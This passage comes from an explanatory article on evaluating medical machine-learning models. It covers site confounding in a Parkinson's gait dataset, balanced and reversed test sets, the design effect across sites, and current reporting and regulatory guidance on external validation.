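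Splitting by person did not help because most of the pairs that the AUC compares come from different sites. The AUC compares each of the 65 people who have Parkinson's with each of the 68 who do not, which makes 4,420 pairs. Only 304 of these (16 × 19, or 7%) are pairs from the same site, VA-Seattle. In the other 93%, a model can rank the pair correctly by recognising the sites. Keeping each person in one fold stops the model from recognising individuals, but every training and test set still contained JHOC patients and Bayview controls. A split by site was impossible, because holding out JHOC or Bayview leaves a test set with only one diagnosis.

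A better collection plan would have yielded far more information from the same number of people. Recruiting 22 patients and 22 controls at each site would have given 1,452 same-site pairs from 132 people, almost five times the actual number.

Adding gait to site, age and sex did not improve the score. In a direct comparison with fixed settings, the AUC changed by −0.0002, with an interval from −0.0020 to 0.0011. Despite the narrow interval, this is weak evidence that gait adds nothing, because the test had little room to show a benefit. Once the model includes site, gait can help only with the 304 pairs within VA-Seattle. Even if gait ranked those pairs with an AUC of 0.668, the overall AUC would rise by only about 0.012. Sifat and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the classifiers they tested.

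### Predict the condition within one label

If a model can tell sites apart, it may only be detecting that one site has more sick people. The next check rules this out by testing whether a model can predict the site among people with the same diagnosis. Using gait, a model could tell Bayview from VA-Seattle among the controls with an AUC of 0.883, and JHOC from VA-Seattle among people with Parkinson's with an AUC of 0.956.

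Much of the difference between the sites' controls probably comes from age, since predicting the site from age and sex alone gave 0.848. Among people with Parkinson's, these gave only 0.749, so gait carried more information about the site than age and sex did. The sites used the same walkway model, software and protocol, so the remaining difference might come from disease severity, how staff gave instructions, or something nobody recorded.

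Sifat and colleagues also shuffled the diagnoses among the people at each site and retrained the model. This destroys any relationship between gait and disease within a site but keeps the number of patients at each site the same. The mean AUC was 0.867, compared with 0.908 for the real diagnoses under the same simplified settings. When they shuffled the diagnoses across all sites, the mean AUC fell to 0.498. The site structure was therefore enough to produce most of the score. The test doesn't measure exactly how much of the score came from the site, because shuffling within sites could not change any diagnosis at JHOC or Bayview, so real differences due to the disease remained there.

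Checks of this kind can raise false alarms, so a team should first try them on data that contain no shortcut. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested a software toolkit this way. The toolkit checks a model's embeddings for traces of attributes such as sex. Three of its detectors flagged a shortcut every time in artificial data without one. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but would have missed the weakest shortcut they planted, which only five detectors flagged. For images, the object-removed test is often easier to interpret.

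### Test on balanced and reversed data

A balanced test set has no link between condition and label, and a reversed one has the opposite link to the training data. Suppose a model is right on 98% of photographs that follow the training pattern (tanks under cloud, empty woods in sunshine) and on 40% of those that break it. Its accuracy is then

98% × s + 40% × (1 − s)

where s is the share of test photographs that follow the pattern. This gives about 95% when s is 0.95, as in the original collection, 69% on a balanced set and 43% on a reversed set with s at 0.05. A model that ignored the weather would score about the same on all three.

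Müller and Berens ran this comparison on networks they had trained on data with a strong link, in which 95% of the examples followed the pattern. "Original" in the table means the test set that came with each collection.

| Task and linked attribute | Original AUC | Balanced AUC | Reversed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, stroke thickness | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays, patient's sex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
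| Deposits in eye scans, an artificial image filter | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

For the X-rays, the network scored no lower on the balanced set than on the original, and only the reversed set showed how much it relied on sex. The shortcut had still lowered the balanced score to 0.79, but a team with only this network could not have known that was low. When Müller and Berens showed the network the rare combinations more often during training, it scored 0.88 on the original and balanced sets and 0.84 on the reversed one. The reversed score for the eye scans is less certain because it varied widely between training runs.

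A reversed set is a stress test. Its score doesn't forecast accuracy in deployment, because few hospitals will have exactly the opposite pattern. The score on a balanced set is closer to the accuracy a team should expect where the link is absent. The number of examples with rare combinations limits the size of both sets. A random test set of 200 tank photographs has only five sunny photographs with tanks and five cloudy ones without, so a balanced set made from it would contain 20 photographs. When many conditions vary together, the team can match the positive and negative cases on all of them, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures.

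The gait data allow neither kind of set across all three sites, because two sites lack one of the diagnoses. Only VA-Seattle, with 16 patients and 19 controls, is close to balanced.

### What the VA-Seattle results can show

Within VA-Seattle, the gait model's AUC was 0.668. This could be luck, because with so few people, random guessing would score between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of studies. But the interval of 0.477 to 0.836 also includes values that would make gait a useful test, so the data cannot show that gait is uninformative. Doctors have good reason to expect some information from it, since Parkinson's visibly changes how people walk. By a standard formula for the error of an AUC, narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 220 patients and 220 controls.

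The model trained at JHOC and Bayview scored 0.576 at VA-Seattle, with an equally wide interval. Sifat and colleagues call this a stress test rather than an external validation, because disease and site were confounded in the training data. The Bayview controls were on average 13 years older than the JHOC patients, so the model may have learned to associate an older person's walk with being healthy. At VA-Seattle, the patients were slightly older than the controls, so the low score may reflect the training data more than the value of gait.

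The pattern was the same when people walked quickly, with an AUC of 0.835 across all sites, 0.506 within VA-Seattle and 0.487 for the model trained at the other two sites. Most of the people were the same in both conditions, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

### Lock the final test

The last check is an external test, or a prospective test on cases that arise after the team has finished the model. Before either test, the team should finalise the model, the cut-off between "yes" and "no", the measure of success and the rule for excluding unusable examples. Someone outside the team should keep the labels. The team then runs the test once and reports the result for each site as well as the average.

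In a prospective test, the model can run alongside normal work, with staff recording its answers but not acting on them. This tests it on the blurred images and unusual patients that curated collections often leave out. The test also needs enough positive cases. Vasilev and colleagues tested their retinal model on 68 real-world cases at one site and measured 64.7% accuracy, with an interval of 52.9 to 76.5%. Only two cases had glaucoma and four had diabetic eye disease, so the test could not show whether the model would catch either.

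### Why more sites are worth more than more images

Images from the same site tend to be easy or hard together, because they share a scanner, a staff and a patient population. Each further image from a site therefore adds less information than an image from a new one. Let σ² be the variance of a single result (right or wrong), and let r be the correlation between two results from the same site. With k sites and m images from each, the variance of the average accuracy is

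(σ² / km) · (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first factor is the variance we would get if the images were independent. The second, which statisticians call the design effect, arises because each image is correlated with the m − 1 others from its site. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

For 2,000 images split evenly across 10 sites, the number per site, m, is 200. If the within-site correlation, r, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the images carry about as much information as 96 independent ones (2,000/20.9). For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the calculation ignores the sites.

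| Sites | Images per site | Total images | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 690 |

The equivalent number of independent images can never exceed k/r, where k is the number of sites and r is the correlation between images from the same site. With ten sites and r = 0.1, the limit is 100, however many images the team collects per site. Collecting 2,000 images across 100 sites instead of ten raises the equivalent number to 690.

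The formula assumes that the sites are equally large and resemble a random sample of the places where the model will be used. It also requires an estimate of r, which is difficult to obtain from only a few sites. A team can instead calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole sites rather than single images, though this is also unreliable with few sites. The design effect matters less when comparing two models on the same images, because a site that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

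### What current guidance recommends

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for reporting medical prediction models. Researchers should describe the sources of their training and test data separately, including dates, the number and location of centres, and any differences between the two sets. They should also report how many people in each source had the predicted outcome, which would have exposed the problem in the gait data. The checklist covers only reporting and does not require a condition-only baseline. Its definition of test data excludes shared participants but not shared sites, so the gait data's split by person would satisfy it.

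Reviewers can judge the quality of a study with a companion tool, PROBAST+AI. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Six further items concern whether the study applies to the reviewer's question. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson’s Disease Detection*, a review of handwriting and drawing tests, used the tool to judge development and evaluation separately. Separate judgements are useful because a carefully trained model can still have a misleading test score.

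Medical-device regulators address shared conditions more directly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of regulators from several countries. According to its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), developers should address every source of dependence between training and test data, including patients, sites and data acquisition methods. They should also consider confounding factors when they test, and do more external validation for riskier devices. A further IMDRF draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), lists differences between validation conditions and conditions of use among the risks to manage. The draft is neither a regulation nor formal guidance.

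The most specific advice comes from the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. The agency gives the example of a dataset in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, and warns that the resulting error is particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same link between instrument and disease. It recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally taking them from sites that supplied no training data. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes similar advice in the agency's guidance on planned changes to AI devices. The January 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

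The FDA also suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Three sites could expose a gross failure, such as that of the COVID-19 detectors, but they cannot give a precise estimate of accuracy across the country. If r is 0.1, patients from three sites provide no more information than 30 independent patients, however many are tested, so the margin of error for a model with 80% accuracy is still about 14 points.

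### Limits of the procedure

A team can tabulate, balance or hold out only the conditions it has recorded. To look for others, it can plot the data in order of collection, inspect the most confident errors, or test a part of the data that should contain no signal, as Baggerly's group did with the noise region. These checks may still miss some conditions. If a shortcut exists at every site, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, even an external test will not reveal it.

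Some projects will never have enough sites. A rare disease may have only two or three specialist centres, each with its own equipment and referral pattern. The team can still report each centre's result separately and limit its claims to those centres.

An external test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 400 external images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 84% by luck. Similar versions make similar errors, so the gain from luck is usually smaller. But if the team keeps adjusting the model until it works at the external hospital, that hospital's images have in effect become development data, even though the model was never trained on them. For this reason, the FDA's draft guidance warns against adjusting a model in response to the test data. The team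 should count every use of the external set, and once it has changed the model in response to a result, it needs a new site for the next final test.
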